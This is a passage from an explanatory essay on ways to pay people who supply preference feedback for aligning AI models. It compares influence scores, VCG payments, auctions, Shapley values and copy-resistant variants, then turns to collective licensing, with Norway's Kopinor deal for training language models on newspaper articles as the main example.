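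For a large model, H is far too big to compute, so Min and colleagues approximated it and compressed each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. With 100,000 labels, the compression took 11.1 hours and the influence scores another 92 seconds. They tested the scores on Anthropic's helpfulness data by asking people to check the 100 labels scored as most harmful. The checkers judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 a tie. In a random 100, they judged 13 wrong. The scores are useful for cleaning a dataset, but less reassuring as a basis for pay, because a developer who docked pay for all 100 labels would punish many people who had done nothing wrong.

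The scores also depend on which comparisons the developer trusts. Min and colleagues were looking for labellers who favour long answers, so they chose a test set in which the better answer was short. With a test set from a different dataset, the scores were much worse at detecting biased labels. Someone who sincerely likes detailed answers would earn less under the first test set than under one that rewarded detail.

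Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) gives more accurate estimates by tracing the effect of each example's weight through every step of training. When they removed random 1 percent portions of the data used to train Gemma-2B, a small language model, the predicted and actual test losses had a correlation of 0.97. Two leading earlier methods did no better than guessing. For each measured output, the calculation takes three to five times as much computing as training the model, but it covers every training example. If the developer can express v as a single score, one such calculation could therefore replace thousands of training runs.

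Even perfect influence scores miss the joint value of feedback, because they predict the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of removing each member. Removing A or B alone costs nothing, so the scores predict no loss from removing both, but the true loss is $60. Ilyas and Engstrom found that their predictions got worse as they removed more of the data, up to 20 percent, because the assumption that effects are linear holds only for small changes.

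Redundancy can also make it hard to find out who supplied something. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that one popular method found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Another method's share fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Much of the problem came from averaging over every word of a document. Scoring only the most relevant words, with a different measure of loss, fixed a good deal of it. But the fix wouldn't raise anyone's leave-one-out pay, because if 50 people teach a model the same fact, removing any one of them makes almost no difference, even if the developer can name all 50.

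### Charging people for their effect on others

Leave-one-out was designed to measure influence. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) points out that if a buyer uses leave-one-out values as prices, sellers can gain by misreporting what their data costs them. The standard remedy in economics is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which also relies on marginal contributions.

1. Each participant reports how much every possible outcome is worth to them.
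2. The organiser chooses the outcome with the highest total.
3. For each participant, the organiser works out which outcome would have won without that participant's report.
4. The participant pays whatever the others lose as a result of the change.

Suppose three hospital departments share a model that can give either cautious answers or brief ones. Cautious answers are worth $50 to oncology. Brief ones are worth $30 to the emergency department and $10 to radiology. The model gives cautious answers because they are worth more in total, $50 against $40. Without oncology, it would have given brief answers, worth $40 to the other two departments, so oncology pays $40. The others pay nothing, because neither changed the outcome. Oncology's net gain is $10, which is what its presence adds to the total value.

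Now suppose the emergency department claims that brief answers are worth $45 to it. Brief answers win by $55 to $50, but the department must pay $40 for something worth only $30 to it. The $40 is the $50 the others would have had minus the $10 they now get. Under VCG, participants do best by reporting honestly because a participant's report affects which outcome wins but not the price they pay for that outcome.

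Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, adapted VCG to fine-tuning one model for several groups, such as departments of a company. Each group reports its size and a reward model describing its preferences. The developer trains the model to maximise the groups' total reward, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Sun and colleagues proved that without payments, a group can usually get a model it likes better by exaggerating, for example by reporting that it dislikes its least favourite answer more than it does. Their payment for group i is

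(the others' total under the model trained without i) − (the others' total under the model trained with i)

with the penalty included in both totals. The payment is never negative, so money flows from the groups to the developer. That makes sense when the groups are customers who care how the model behaves. It also reverses C's position. As a supplier of rare information, C earns the most under leave-one-out. As a group whose unusual tastes pull a shared model away from what everyone else wants, C would pay the most. The developer can still give each group a fixed sum for taking part without spoiling the incentive to be honest, provided that the sum doesn't depend on the group's own report.

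Exact payments require an extra training run for each group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts: comparing the final model with versions saved during training, which needs no extra runs but no longer guarantees honesty, or stopping the extra runs early, which preserves honesty but may produce negative payments. They tested the mechanism on Llama-2 7B with two groups, one wanting harmless answers and the other funny ones, and again with two groups that wanted different things from summaries. Inflating a group's size or exaggerating its preferences got it a better model, but the payment rose by more than the benefit, so groups did best by reporting truthfully in every case. The experiment covered only those two kinds of lie, and the developer chose among ready-made blends of models instead of training new ones. The theory also requires an objective that adds up the groups' rewards, so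 it doesn't cover a developer who wants to do as well as possible by the worst-off group.

### Buying feedback at auction

Most hired annotators don't use the finished model and have no stake in how it behaves, so charging them for their influence makes no sense. A developer can instead run VCG in reverse, as an auction in which contributors report the least they would accept. Suppose A would do the work for $5, B for $10 and C for $5. The developer does best to hire A and C, gaining $90 − $10 = $80. Without A, it would hire B and C and gain $75. A receives the $5 bid plus the $5 difference between those gains, or $10. This rewards honest bids, because A would still get $10 after asking for $9 and would lose the job to B after asking for $11. C, who is harder to replace, gets $60. The total of $70 is less than the $90 the work is worth, but the auction doesn't guarantee this. If B isn't available,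 A and C each get $60, and the developer again pays $120 for work worth $90.

*VickreyFeedback* (Zhang and Duan, 2024) tried a simpler auction for preference data, with language models rather than people as the sellers. For each instruction, four models each submit a response and declare its quality. The two with the highest declared quality win, and each receives a payment based on the runner-up's declared quality. Zhang and Duan simulated this with UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 instructions with four responses each, using GPT-4's ratings as the declared quality. The auction version of the dataset pairs the best response with the second best, whereas the ordinary version pairs it with a random one of the other three.

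With a quarter of the data, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the auction pairs beat one trained on the ordinary pairs, but the ordinary pairs overtook them as the amount of data grew. The auction had selected better but less varied responses. It took more from the newest models and left out most of the bad responses, so the trained model had fewer examples of what to avoid. When training gave extra weight to pairs with a large gap in quality, the two approaches tied on the full dataset. Each auction pair cost more, since better responses tended to be longer, but the auction pairs were better value on a small budget.

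These results are about which responses to buy. They can't show that the auction makes sellers honest, because the simulation assumed honesty. Zhang and Duan say truthful bidding is each seller's best strategy, but this is doubtful because the runner-up's own declaration sets the runner-up's pay. A seller with a response of quality 8, facing rivals at 10 and 6, could declare 9.9 and collect more. A standard auction for two items prevents this by using the best losing bid to set the price. The auction also judges each response without regard to what the developer has already bought. It pays for quality and ignores marginal contribution, so the loss of variety is to be expected.

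### Deciding what to collect next

Marginal contribution is most useful for deciding what to buy. A developer who already has A's labels should offer nothing for B's and up to $60 for C's, which the developer couldn't learn from a flat rate or a quality auction. B loses little if told in advance that the developer doesn't need more labels from that community, whereas leave-one-out pay would give B nothing for work already done. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar market, in which buyers use estimates of each dataset's value to decide what to purchase on a limited budget, and sellers see the estimates before setting a price. It also finds that buyers who underpay gain at first but lose later, because poor pay reduces the amount and quality of annotation.

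For this purpose, the developer can estimate what another thousand labels from Brazil or about medicine would add, without valuing each person's contribution. A group's effect is easier to detect than one person's, and leaving out each of Community Alignment's five countries in turn would take six training runs instead of thousands. The developer can't know what C's labels are worth before seeing any, but it can buy a small sample first, or look for prompts on which the reward model gives nearly even odds and so has the most to learn. It can then offer a higher hourly rate for the kinds of feedback it lacks, and still pay everyone for their time.

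Paying people for the value they add when they join also makes the payments add up to the total value. If A joins first and gets $30, and C joins next and gets $60, the total is $90. But what each person gets for the same labels depends on the order in which they join. If C joins before A, C gets $30 and A gets $60, and if B joins before A, A gets nothing.

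## Shares by average contribution: the Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to keep the joining order from affecting each person's share. Each person receives the average of what they would add on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined. A, B and C could have joined in six orders.

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
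| A, B, C | $30 | $0 | $60 |
| A, C, B | $30 | $0 | $60 |
| B, A, C | $0 | $30 | $60 |
| B, C, A | $0 | $30 | $60 |
| C, A, B | $60 | $0 | $30 |
| C, B, A | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | $20 | $20 | $50 |

Each row adds up to $90, so the averages do too. Unlike leave-one-out pay, the Shapley value also credits A and B for what each added when joining before the other.

A still loses money when B joins. With only A and C, each gets $45. With B, A's share drops to $20, C's rises to $50, and B gets $20 for labels that add nothing to what A and C already supplied, so A has a reason to keep similar people out. The developer pays $90 either way, so unlike under leave-one-out, it can't cut its bill by recruiting people it doesn't need.

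Ten contributors could join in 3.6 million orders, so the usual formula groups the orders by who has already joined. With n contributors, the share of contributor i is the sum, over every coalition S that doesn't include i, of

|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of people in S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those people come before i. A comes first in a third of the orders and adds $30, and comes second, after C, in a sixth of them and adds $60. In the rest, B has already joined and A adds nothing. A's share is therefore $10 + $10 = $20.

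### Four axioms and one answer

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets four conditions.

- The shares add up to the value of the whole group's feedback.
- Two people who would add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Someone who would add nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- If the developer's value is the sum of two measures, such as one for politeness and one for accuracy, each person's share is the sum of their shares under the two.

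We can see why these conditions leave only one answer by breaking the $90 into pieces, each of which counts only when every member of a particular group takes part. A, B and C each have a piece worth $30. A and B share a piece worth −$30, because their feedback overlaps. A and C share a piece worth $30 for combining the two communities, and so do B and C. But the developer gains from that combination only once, so all three share a piece worth −$30. The value of any coalition is the sum of the pieces whose members all belong to it.

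The first three conditions determine how each piece is split. People outside the group get nothing, and those inside split it equally because they are interchangeable. The fourth condition then lets us add up each person's shares of the pieces. A gets 30 − 15 + 15 − 10 = $20, and C gets 30 + 15 + 15 − 10 = $50.

Anyone who prefers another division has to reject at least one condition. The fourth is the easiest to doubt, because it is more about consistent bookkeeping than fairness. The third is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't apply to B, who adds nothing to a coalition that includes A but would add $30 to an empty one.

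If all the labels in a large dataset are interchangeable, the second condition gives them equal shares, and the Shapley value becomes a flat rate per label. It differs from flat pay only when contributors differ, so a developer who can't measure those differences gains little by adopting it.

### Would anyone do better by leaving?

A division can meet all four conditions and still give some contributors a reason to leave. A and C get $70 between them under the Shapley value, but their feedback would be worth $90 without B. If they can sell it as a pair, they could gain $20.

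In economics, the core is the set of divisions that no subgroup could improve on by leaving. In this example the core is empty, so no split of the $90 satisfies everybody. To keep A and C from leaving together, the developer would have to give them the whole $90, and B would get nothing. To keep B and C from leaving together, it would have to give A nothing. But A and B could each get $30 by selling alone, so they would leave rather than accept nothing.

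The next best option is the least core, which lets every subgroup fall short of what it could get alone but makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. If that shortfall is e, B must get at least $30 − e to stay, and at most e for A and C to stay. The smallest e that meets both conditions is $15, which gives A and B $15 each and C $60. The largest shortfall is $20 under the Shapley value and $30 under equal shares.

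The least core gives C more because C has better alternatives, so it measures bargaining strength as much as contribution. It also assumes that a group that leaves can find a buyer who will pay the full v. That may be realistic for a few publishers or patient groups, but annotators whom a vendor hires one by one usually don't know who else is on the project. Without B, any split that gives A and C at least $30 each is in the core, including the Shapley split of $45 each.

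The usual problem is that contributions overlap. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) note in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that when each contribution adds less value as the group grows, contributors may have no incentive to form the full group.

Contributors who want the model itself, such as hospitals pooling their records, don't have to divide a fixed sum, because the developer can give each of them a copy. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) studies a scheme in which the person who contributed most gets the full model and the others get weaker versions. It averages percentage improvements instead of absolute ones, so raising accuracy from 10 to 20 percent counts 45 times as much as raising it from 90 to 92, instead of five times. In the running example, C would get a model worth $90,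 and A and B would each get one worth $22.50, less than the $30 models they could have built alone. The scheme has a setting that makes rewards more equal. At its midpoint, A and B would each get a model worth $45, and C would still get the full one. The scheme doesn't help annotators who need money rather than a model.

### The cost of computing it

To calculate exact Shapley values, a developer has to know v for every coalition, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 training runs for n contributors. Three contributors require seven runs, and twenty require more than a million. For the 3,600 annotators of Community Alignment, the number of runs has over a thousand digits.

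Researchers have nevertheless found many uses for the Shapley value. In 2019 Ghorbani and Zou introduced Data Shapley, which treats each training example as a player and averages what it adds to a model's performance. Tamine and colleagues report that others have since used this approach to find mislabelled examples and price datasets. There are also proposals to pay copyright owners Shapley shares when developers train generative AI on their work. This would give a collecting society one possible formula for dividing its fees. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) note in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* that such proposals usually treat each owner's whole collection as one player. They tested their own version on the image generator Stable Diffusion.

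The standard shortcut is to average over a random sample of joining orders. In *A Marketplace for Data*, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018) designed a market for forecasting data and derived a formula for the number of orders that guarantees a given accuracy. For 100 sellers, getting every share within five percentage points of its true value with 95 percent confidence takes about 74,000 orders, each needing up to 100 training runs. The formula is cautious, so fewer orders may be enough in practice. But the average share is only one percent of the pool, so a five-point error would make the payments meaningless. Sampling is practical when training takes seconds, as it can for a simple forecasting model, but not when each run means aligning a language model.

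### Nine training runs instead of 511

Tamine and colleagues found a way to train only one model per contributor. It works for DPO and similar methods, which adjust a model's log-probabilities relative to a reference model, usually the model that training started from.

They propose sequential preference optimisation, in which the developer trains on one contributor's data at a time and uses the resulting model as both the starting point and the reference for the next. The training objective depends only on how the log-probabilities change relative to the reference. If each stage of training reaches its exact optimum, a contributor's data therefore shifts the balance between any two responses by the same amount wherever it comes in the sequence. The order stops mattering, and the shifts add up:

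log p_S(y) = log p₀(y) + sum over i in S of [log pᵢ(y) − log p₀(y)] + constant

Here p₀(y) is the probability the starting model gives to response y, pᵢ(y) the probability after training on contributor i's data alone, and p_S(y) the probability after training on the data from everyone in coalition S. The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability. If A's data alone makes the first answer twice as likely as the second, and C's data alone makes it three times as likely, then training on both makes it six times as likely, and you can calculate this without training the combined model.

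Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so Tamine and colleagues tested how well the formula holds. They split UltraFeedback into nine sources by where its prompts came from, and used four small language models, the smallest with 135 million parameters. They measured how strongly each model favoured the better response on 512 held-out comparisons. They trained some models on three, six or nine sources in different orders, and repeated the same order with different random seeds to measure chance variation. Changing the order, or using the formula instead of training the combined model, never shifted the results by more than twice that variation.

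They then calculated Shapley values for the nine sources. The starting model wrote 16 short responses to each prompt. For each of the 512 possible coalitions, including the empty one, the formula picked the response that coalition would rank highest, and a reward model scored it. This took nine training runs instead of 511. They repeated the calculation with three reward models, and the results were broadly similar on which sources helped. Most of the sources from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks, had values near zero. Two collections of chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and UltraChat, had values distinct from the rest mainly under UltraRM, a reward model from the same project as UltraFeedback, so payments based on UltraRM alone would have been different for these two.

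The players here are datasets rather than people, and UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4, so there was no human labeller to pay. The method could suit a developer buying data from nine organisations, but paying Community Alignment's annotators individually would still take 3,600 training runs, each on one person's few labels. The developer would also have to sample coalitions, because the formula avoids training a model for each one, but each model must still be evaluated.

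It is also unclear how accurate the final shares are. Tamine and colleagues checked the formula on a few coalitions but didn't compare the resulting Shapley values with values from 511 separate runs, which would have cost too much. An error twice the ordinary variation may be acceptable for research but large compared with the gap between two people's pay.

The formula can score existing complete responses but can't generate new ones, because finding the probability of the next word would require adding up the scores of every possible continuation. The starting model wrote all the candidate responses, so a source gets no credit for teaching the model answers that the starting model would never have written.

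Developers normally train on all their data together, which can give a different model from sequential training even if both reach their optimum. On the smallest model, the difference was 1.2 to 1.4 times the ordinary variation. The two versions disagreed about which response was better on 1.3 percent of comparisons when there were three sources and 3 percent when there were nine. The difference could matter more when feedback is redundant. If A and B supply identical pairs, pooled training at its optimum would shift the model's preferences only as far as A's pairs alone would, but sequential training shifts them twice as far. The method could therefore credit B for moving the model even though B told the developer nothing new.

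### Points as a cheap substitute

A developer could also pay by a simple rule that roughly follows the Shapley value. *Crowd-SFT* (Sotiropoulos, Valapu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a competition in which groups of users each fine-tune their own copy of a model. The best copy becomes the starting point for the next round. With three groups, each person in the best group gets three points, each in the second gets two, and each in the last gets one. The groups then change, so over many rounds, people who help whichever group they join should collect more points.

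Sotiropoulos and colleagues tried the competition between copies on a real language model, but tested the points only in a simulation. Each simulated user was a set of film preferences from MovieLens, a public dataset of ratings, and each group's "model" was a point that the group pulled towards its members' average taste. One randomly chosen user served as the expert and picked the winning group. The expert chose the model closest to their own taste 95 percent of the time and a wrong one otherwise. After 100 rounds, the researchers compared each user's points with an estimate of that user's Shapley value.

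The points were correlated with Shapley values, more strongly when the grouping involved some randomness, because fixed rules for forming groups tended to lock in early impressions of who was useful. But the correlation weakened as the number of users rose from 10 to 100, regardless of how groups were formed and models judged. Using more groups only partly offset this, and 100 users is still very few for a preference dataset. The abstract describes the points as closely aligned with Shapley values, but the results section says the system "struggles to approximate Shapley values as user populations grow".

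Even a high correlation wouldn't make the payments right. With three groups, a user gets between 100 and 300 points over 100 rounds, so the best-paid user can earn at most three times as much as the worst-paid, however unequal their contributions. Someone who adds nothing still gets at least 100 points, which violates Shapley's third condition. The points also reward people for sharing the expert's taste, which may be what a developer wants when annotators stand in for its own staff, but not when it wants to learn what the public thinks. The simulation had no human participants and assumed that everyone was honest.

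### Opening a second account

Paying by Shapley value gives people a reason to pretend to be several contributors. Suppose D and E supply identical feedback, worth $90 to the developer however many copies it has, so each gets $45. If D opens a second account and submits the same labels again, the developer sees three identical contributors and pays each $30, so D collects $60 and E gets $30. Agarwal and colleagues used the same example to argue that the Shapley value alone isn't enough for goods that people can copy freely.

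Han and colleagues proved that when returns diminish and copies add no value, copying never lowers a contributor's total payment. As the number of copies grows, the total approaches the value of the person's data alone. The first copy brings the largest gain. D's second account adds $15, the third $7.50 and the fourth $4.50.

When contributions are complements, opening a duplicate account can lower a person's total pay. If only A and C take part, each gets $45, but if A opens a second account, A's total falls to $40. The duplicate makes it more likely that one of A's accounts joins before C, when A's labels add only $30 instead of $60. With more copies, A's total would fall towards $30. If B also takes part, duplication is profitable again. A second account raises B's total from $20 to $25, while A's falls to $12.50 and C's rises to $52.50.

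People whose data has complementary parts can gain by splitting it between accounts. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives the example of two contributors whose data is worthless unless the developer has both. Under the Shapley value, each gets half. If one of them splits their data between two accounts, and the developer needs all of it, each of the three accounts gets a third, so the person with two accounts gets two thirds. A rule that pays every account its exact Shapley value therefore can't be proof against false names.

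Organisations can do this too, by dividing their data among subsidiaries, which Lee and colleagues call a shell company attack. They proved that, on average, this raises the owner's total payment if the benefit of extra data shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly. The logarithmic curve that Bai and colleagues fitted to their reward models has this shape. Lee and colleagues' remedy is to calculate a Shapley value for each data point and pay each organisation the sum for its points, so regrouping the same data doesn't change the total payment. This requires weaker versions of two of Shapley's conditions, since an organisation that adds nothing as a whole can still get paid if some of its data points would have been useful to smaller coalitions. It also needs at least roughly as many evaluations of v as there are data points. Burnat and Davidson point out that the method can't stop people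 from adding copies, because it assumes a fixed dataset.

### What copy-resistant rules give up

Agarwal and colleagues proved that if sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out the full amount and prevent gains from copying. In the case of D and E, a developer that sees three identical accounts can't tell whether they belong to three people or two. If it treats the accounts equally and pays out everything, each account gets a third, so whoever owns two gets two thirds.

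Copy-resistant rules therefore usually leave some of the money unpaid. Agarwal and colleagues' similarity penalty reduces a seller's Shapley share for every other seller with similar data, and in the version they analysed, each exact copy halves it. The Banzhaf value, a related measure from the study of voting power, gives every coalition equal weight, as if each of the other contributors tossed a coin to decide whether to join. Han and colleagues' Robust Shapley value gives less weight to what people add to small coalitions, where copies earn the most. The rules give the following results for D and E.

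| Rule | D and E with one account each | D with two accounts | E after D's copy | Left unpaid after the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | $45 each | $60 | $30 | $0 |
| Banzhaf value | $45 each | $45 | $22.50 | $22.50 |
| Robust Shapley value | $45 each | $30 | $15 | $45 |
| Similarity penalty | $22.50 each | $15 | $7.50 | $67.50 |
| Leave-one-out | $0 each | $0 | $0 | $90 |

D now gains from copying only under the Shapley value. But E, who did nothing wrong, loses at least half their pay under every copy-resistant rule that had paid them anything. Under the Banzhaf value, D can do this to E without losing any pay. The developer keeps the unpaid money, so it has little reason to look for duplicates. Scaling up the payments to use the whole $90 wouldn't fix this, because D has two of the three identical accounts and would get $60 again.

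The Banzhaf value can also cost the developer more than the feedback is worth. In the running example it gives A and B $22.50 each and C $52.50, which comes to $97.50 for a model worth $90.

A similarity penalty is especially awkward for preference labels. Most comparisons offer only two choices, so honest people who share an opinion often give the same answers. A and B would each lose half their $20 for agreeing, and anyone who knew the rule could earn more by giving unusual answers.

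Another approach keeps the same division rule but changes how the developer measures value. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes an experiment in which two parties trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits, one supplying zeros and eights and the other twos and eights. When the second party added copies of itself, the combined Shapley value of that party and its copies rose, and the honest party's fell. With a value function designed to ignore replicas, the two parties' shares stayed equal.

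Burnat and Davidson instead group near-identical data into clusters, calculate a Shapley value for each cluster, and divide it among the accounts in the cluster. They tested this in a simulated market with eight providers, one of whom opened three accounts. When that provider also copied data, they earned 1.74 times their honest pay under the ordinary Shapley value, but only 0.96 times with clustering. When they divided their data among the accounts without copying any, they still earned 1.61 times their honest pay, because the accounts held no near-identical data to group.

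Loosening the similarity threshold did not solve the problem. The software began to merge the data of unrelated providers, and the cheat who divided their data earned 1.84 times their honest pay. The right threshold also depended on the kind of data. On news articles, a threshold of 0.90 caught the near-copies but 0.95 missed them, while on photographs 0.90 and above worked.

Comparing labels cannot show whether two accounts belong to the same person, so, as Burnat and Davidson conclude, the buyer needs other evidence, such as identity checks or links between accounts. Charging for accounts would help too. If a new account cost $10, D would still open a second one to gain $15, but not a third to gain $7.50. A vendor that knows its workers by name can prevent most duplicate accounts before it calculates any shares, but a public website that collects feedback from anonymous users cannot.

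## Collective licensing: one fee, divided by rule

Collecting societies pay authors and publishers when schools copy from thousands of books, even though nobody can say what each page added to a pupil's education. They license many rightsholders' works together, charge one fee and divide it by published rules. A similar arrangement for alignment feedback would need a price only for all the contributions combined, and the parties would negotiate that price rather than measure the feedback's value.

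### The case for selling the whole pool

One argument for this approach is that tracing value uses money that could have gone to contributors. In November 2026, journalists at Norwegian newspapers were about to receive their first payments for articles used in AI training, from a pot of 45 million kroner (about $4.5 million at ten kroner to the dollar). Everyone at the same newspaper would get the same amount. In *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul*, Greger (2026) asked Dag Idar Tryggestad, leader of the Norwegian Union of Journalists, why the organisers had not divided the money more individually. Tryggestad replied that they would have had to employ people to do it, and that spending millions from the pot on administration made no sense.

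Buyers of training data also tend to want the whole pool. The Norwegian payments come from a licence between the National Library of Norway, which trains the models, and Kopinor, the society that collects for Norwegian authors and publishers. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) lets rightsholders withdraw their articles, but only on the understanding that the remaining collection stays representative in volume, language, genre and period. If it doesn't, the Library can ask to renegotiate the fee or end the agreement. No single article is representative, so it's hard to see how anyone could divide such a fee into a price per article.

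A, B and C from the running example would also bargain better together. A and B supply the same information, so a developer that negotiates with them separately can play one off against the other until both accept almost nothing. A society representing all three could ask for any fee up to $90, because it could withhold all of their feedback.

A single licence also saves developers thousands of negotiations, which matters most to small developers. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, a legal analysis, cites a count of more than 79 deals between AI developers and individual rightsholders from March 2023 to February 2025. It notes that only well-funded companies can license training data this way.

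In return, contributors accept a rough division of the fee. A journalist whose reporting improved the model a lot gets the same share as a colleague whose articles added nothing.

### How a collecting society works

A society needs a mandate before it can sell licences. Kopinor's 23 member organisations, which represent authors and publishers, authorised it in 2025 to license their works for AI, according to its annual report, *Årsmelding 2025* (2026). Norwegian law also allows extended collective licences, under which a representative society's deal covers non-members' works of the same kind unless they opt out. Without that rule, a buyer would have to check who wrote every article and whether they had joined.

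The society then sets a tariff. In 2025, Kopinor's basic price was 1.284 kroner per copied page. Kopinor negotiates separately with large customers, and usually bills by the number of employees or students so that nobody has to count pages. Both sides use surveys of how much people copy in their negotiations.

Kopinor took in 493.5 million kroner in 2025, including interest, and spent 51.5 million, or 10.4 percent, on running costs. It distributes the rest in two ways. Where records identify the work, as with texts in public exams, Kopinor pays the author or publisher directly. Norwegian rightsholders got 38.3 million kroner this way in 2025. Another 292.7 million went to the member organisations, because nobody knew exactly whose works the customers had copied. Kopinor uses sample surveys to estimate how much of the copied material was news text, photographs, fiction and so on, and the organisations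 negotiate fixed percentages of each category. An internal tribunal settles disputes, such as one in 2025 between two writers' associations over the money for adult fiction.

The organisations don't pass all of this on as cash. The journalists' union, Norsk Journalistlag, manages its money on behalf of both members and non-members, according to its *Åpenhetsrapport 2025* (2026). Its budget for the money, *NJ Vederlagsbudsjett 2026* (2025), includes 3.4 million kroner for copyright work, almost a million for freelancers' courses and travel, and 100,000 for courses for unemployed people.

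If Kopinor can't locate a rightsholder or get their payment details within three years, it divides that rightsholder's share among its member organisations in proportion to what each received the year before. It also sets aside some of the collective money for claims from people no member organisation represents. After three years, its board can spend what is left on international solidarity work or on promoting copyright.

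Better usage data can change who gets paid even if the fee stays the same. TONO, the Norwegian music society, adopted a new settlement model that more closely reflects what Norwegians listen to. Payments to its own members fell from 374.8 million kroner in 2024 to 335 million in 2025, while payments to foreign composers and publishers rose from 366.9 million to 379.8 million. TONO's chief executive attributed the fall mainly to the new model and partly to delayed payments for background music. A society for alignment feedback could expect similar arguments over which test of the AI model should determine payments.

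### A distribution rule in numbers

Kopinor's *Beregningsdokument for Vederlag fra Nasjonalbiblioteket for periodiske publikasjoner* (2025) shows in full how Kopinor divided the fee that the National Library paid for making periodicals available in 2024.

| Step | Kroner |
|---|---|
| Fee from the National Library | 390,558 |
| Running costs | −32,398 |
| Left to distribute | 358,160 |
| Publishers' share (22.5%) | 80,586 |
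| Authors' share (77.5%) | 277,574 |
| Part of the authors' share for the Sámi collecting society (1%) | 2,776 |
| Part of the authors' share for the other authors' organisations (99%) | 274,798 |

Kopinor then used statistics to divide the 274,798 kroner between two types of publication and twelve types of material. Photographs in journals accounted for 23.156 percent, or 63,632 kroner. Under fixed percentages, the journalists' union and the specialised press association each got 31.25 percent of that (19,885 kroner), the professional photographers' association got 25 percent (15,908 kroner) and the fine art photographers' association got 12.5 percent (7,954 kroner). After every other category was divided the same way, the journalists' union had a total of 112,874 kroner, or 41 percent of the authors' money, and the dramatists' association had 41 kroner.

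This is a lot of bookkeeping to divide 41 kroner, but anyone with a calculator can check it, unlike an influence score or a sampled Shapley value. They can't check whether the percentages are fair, because those come from negotiation. The current percentages for university copying are in Kopinor's *Fordelingsavtaler for vederlag for kopiering i universiteter og høgskoler* (2026). The organisations agreed on them at three meetings in October 2025 and described them as status quo solutions based on historical percentages. They also noted that their adjustments didn't reflect changes in how representative particular organisations were.

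### Licences for AI training

Several collecting societies now offer licences for AI training. STIM, the Swedish music society, launched one in September 2025 and called it the world's first collective AI licence for music. The Copyright Licensing Agency in the UK has announced a Generative AI Training Licence, and the Copyright Clearance Center in the US has introduced a collective AI licence. Wolters Kluwer calls these early efforts and cites a 2025 Council of the EU questionnaire, which found that societies in the EU still rarely license works for AI training.

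All three licences are voluntary, so they cover only people who know about them and choose to join. Small creators often don't join, although AI may threaten their income most. The developer therefore gets an incomplete catalogue and can still face claims from anyone outside it. The largest AI companies can also bypass a society and negotiate directly with big publishers and labels, which weakens the society's position.

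Half of the licence revenue from GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, goes into a pooled fund for rightsholders, who are paid according to usage instead of receiving a fixed fee. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* warns that this could be "50% of next to nothing", because benchmarks so far suggest that the model can't compete with its rivals. Contributors therefore carry the risk of low revenue, which a flat rate would leave with the developer.

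In Norway the state pays a fixed sum. The Library owes 45 million kroner for 2026, and the fee then rises with consumer prices. Neither side can end the agreement before 1 January 2028. For now the models can train only on articles published before 2025. The licence doesn't cover photographs, video or the specialised press, and it forbids specialised models that could deliver news services. Companies and public bodies can use the finished models free of charge, on conditions meant to protect the newspapers.

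Nobody based the 45 million on an estimate of what the articles were worth to a model. The Library's research project, Mímir, had compared models and found that training on Norwegian newspapers and books improved them. That was a reason to pay for the material, but it didn't show how much to pay. Pernille Børset of MBL, the media businesses' association that negotiated the deal, told Greger that the right price had been hard to find because nobody had done this before.

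The scheme also depends on the annual state budget. Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), an open letter to the culture minister, complains that the 2027 budget proposal funds the newspapers' second year but not books, although Kopinor and the Library have finished negotiating a book licence. The letter describes the two collections as complementary, since newspapers supply current language and public debate while books supply long arguments and specialist knowledge. Its three signatories represent Kopinor, book publishers and non-fiction writers, so they have an interest in saying this. But if they are right, leaving out the books also makes the newspapers less useful than they could be.

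### How Norway divided the 45 million kroner

The newspaper money was part of a record 263 million kroner that Kopinor paid out in September 2026, according to Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere*. MBL and the journalists' union then arranged the division, which Greger described in November. Publishers and journalists each get half. Only journalists who produce text are paid, because the models train only on text. The organisers set aside one pot for freelancers and another for NTB, the national news agency, and allotted the rest to individual newspapers. Each newspaper's text journalists share their part equally, whether or not they belong to the union.

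Tryggestad expected a typical payment of 2,000 to 4,000 kroner. Aftenposten, a large Oslo newspaper, gets about 450,000 kroner, far more than Fjuken, a small local one. But each recipient at Fjuken gets more because fewer people share the money. The highest individual payments are close to 10,000 kroner. Greger asked MBL and the union how much each newspaper would get, and they supplied only a list of the newspapers. Outsiders therefore can't check this division, though they can check the one for periodicals.

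The equal split between publishers and journalists gives journalists a smaller share than they get from university copying, where authors receive 70 percent of the money for newspaper material. At that rate, the journalists' side would have received 31.5 million kroner instead of 22.5 million, before costs.

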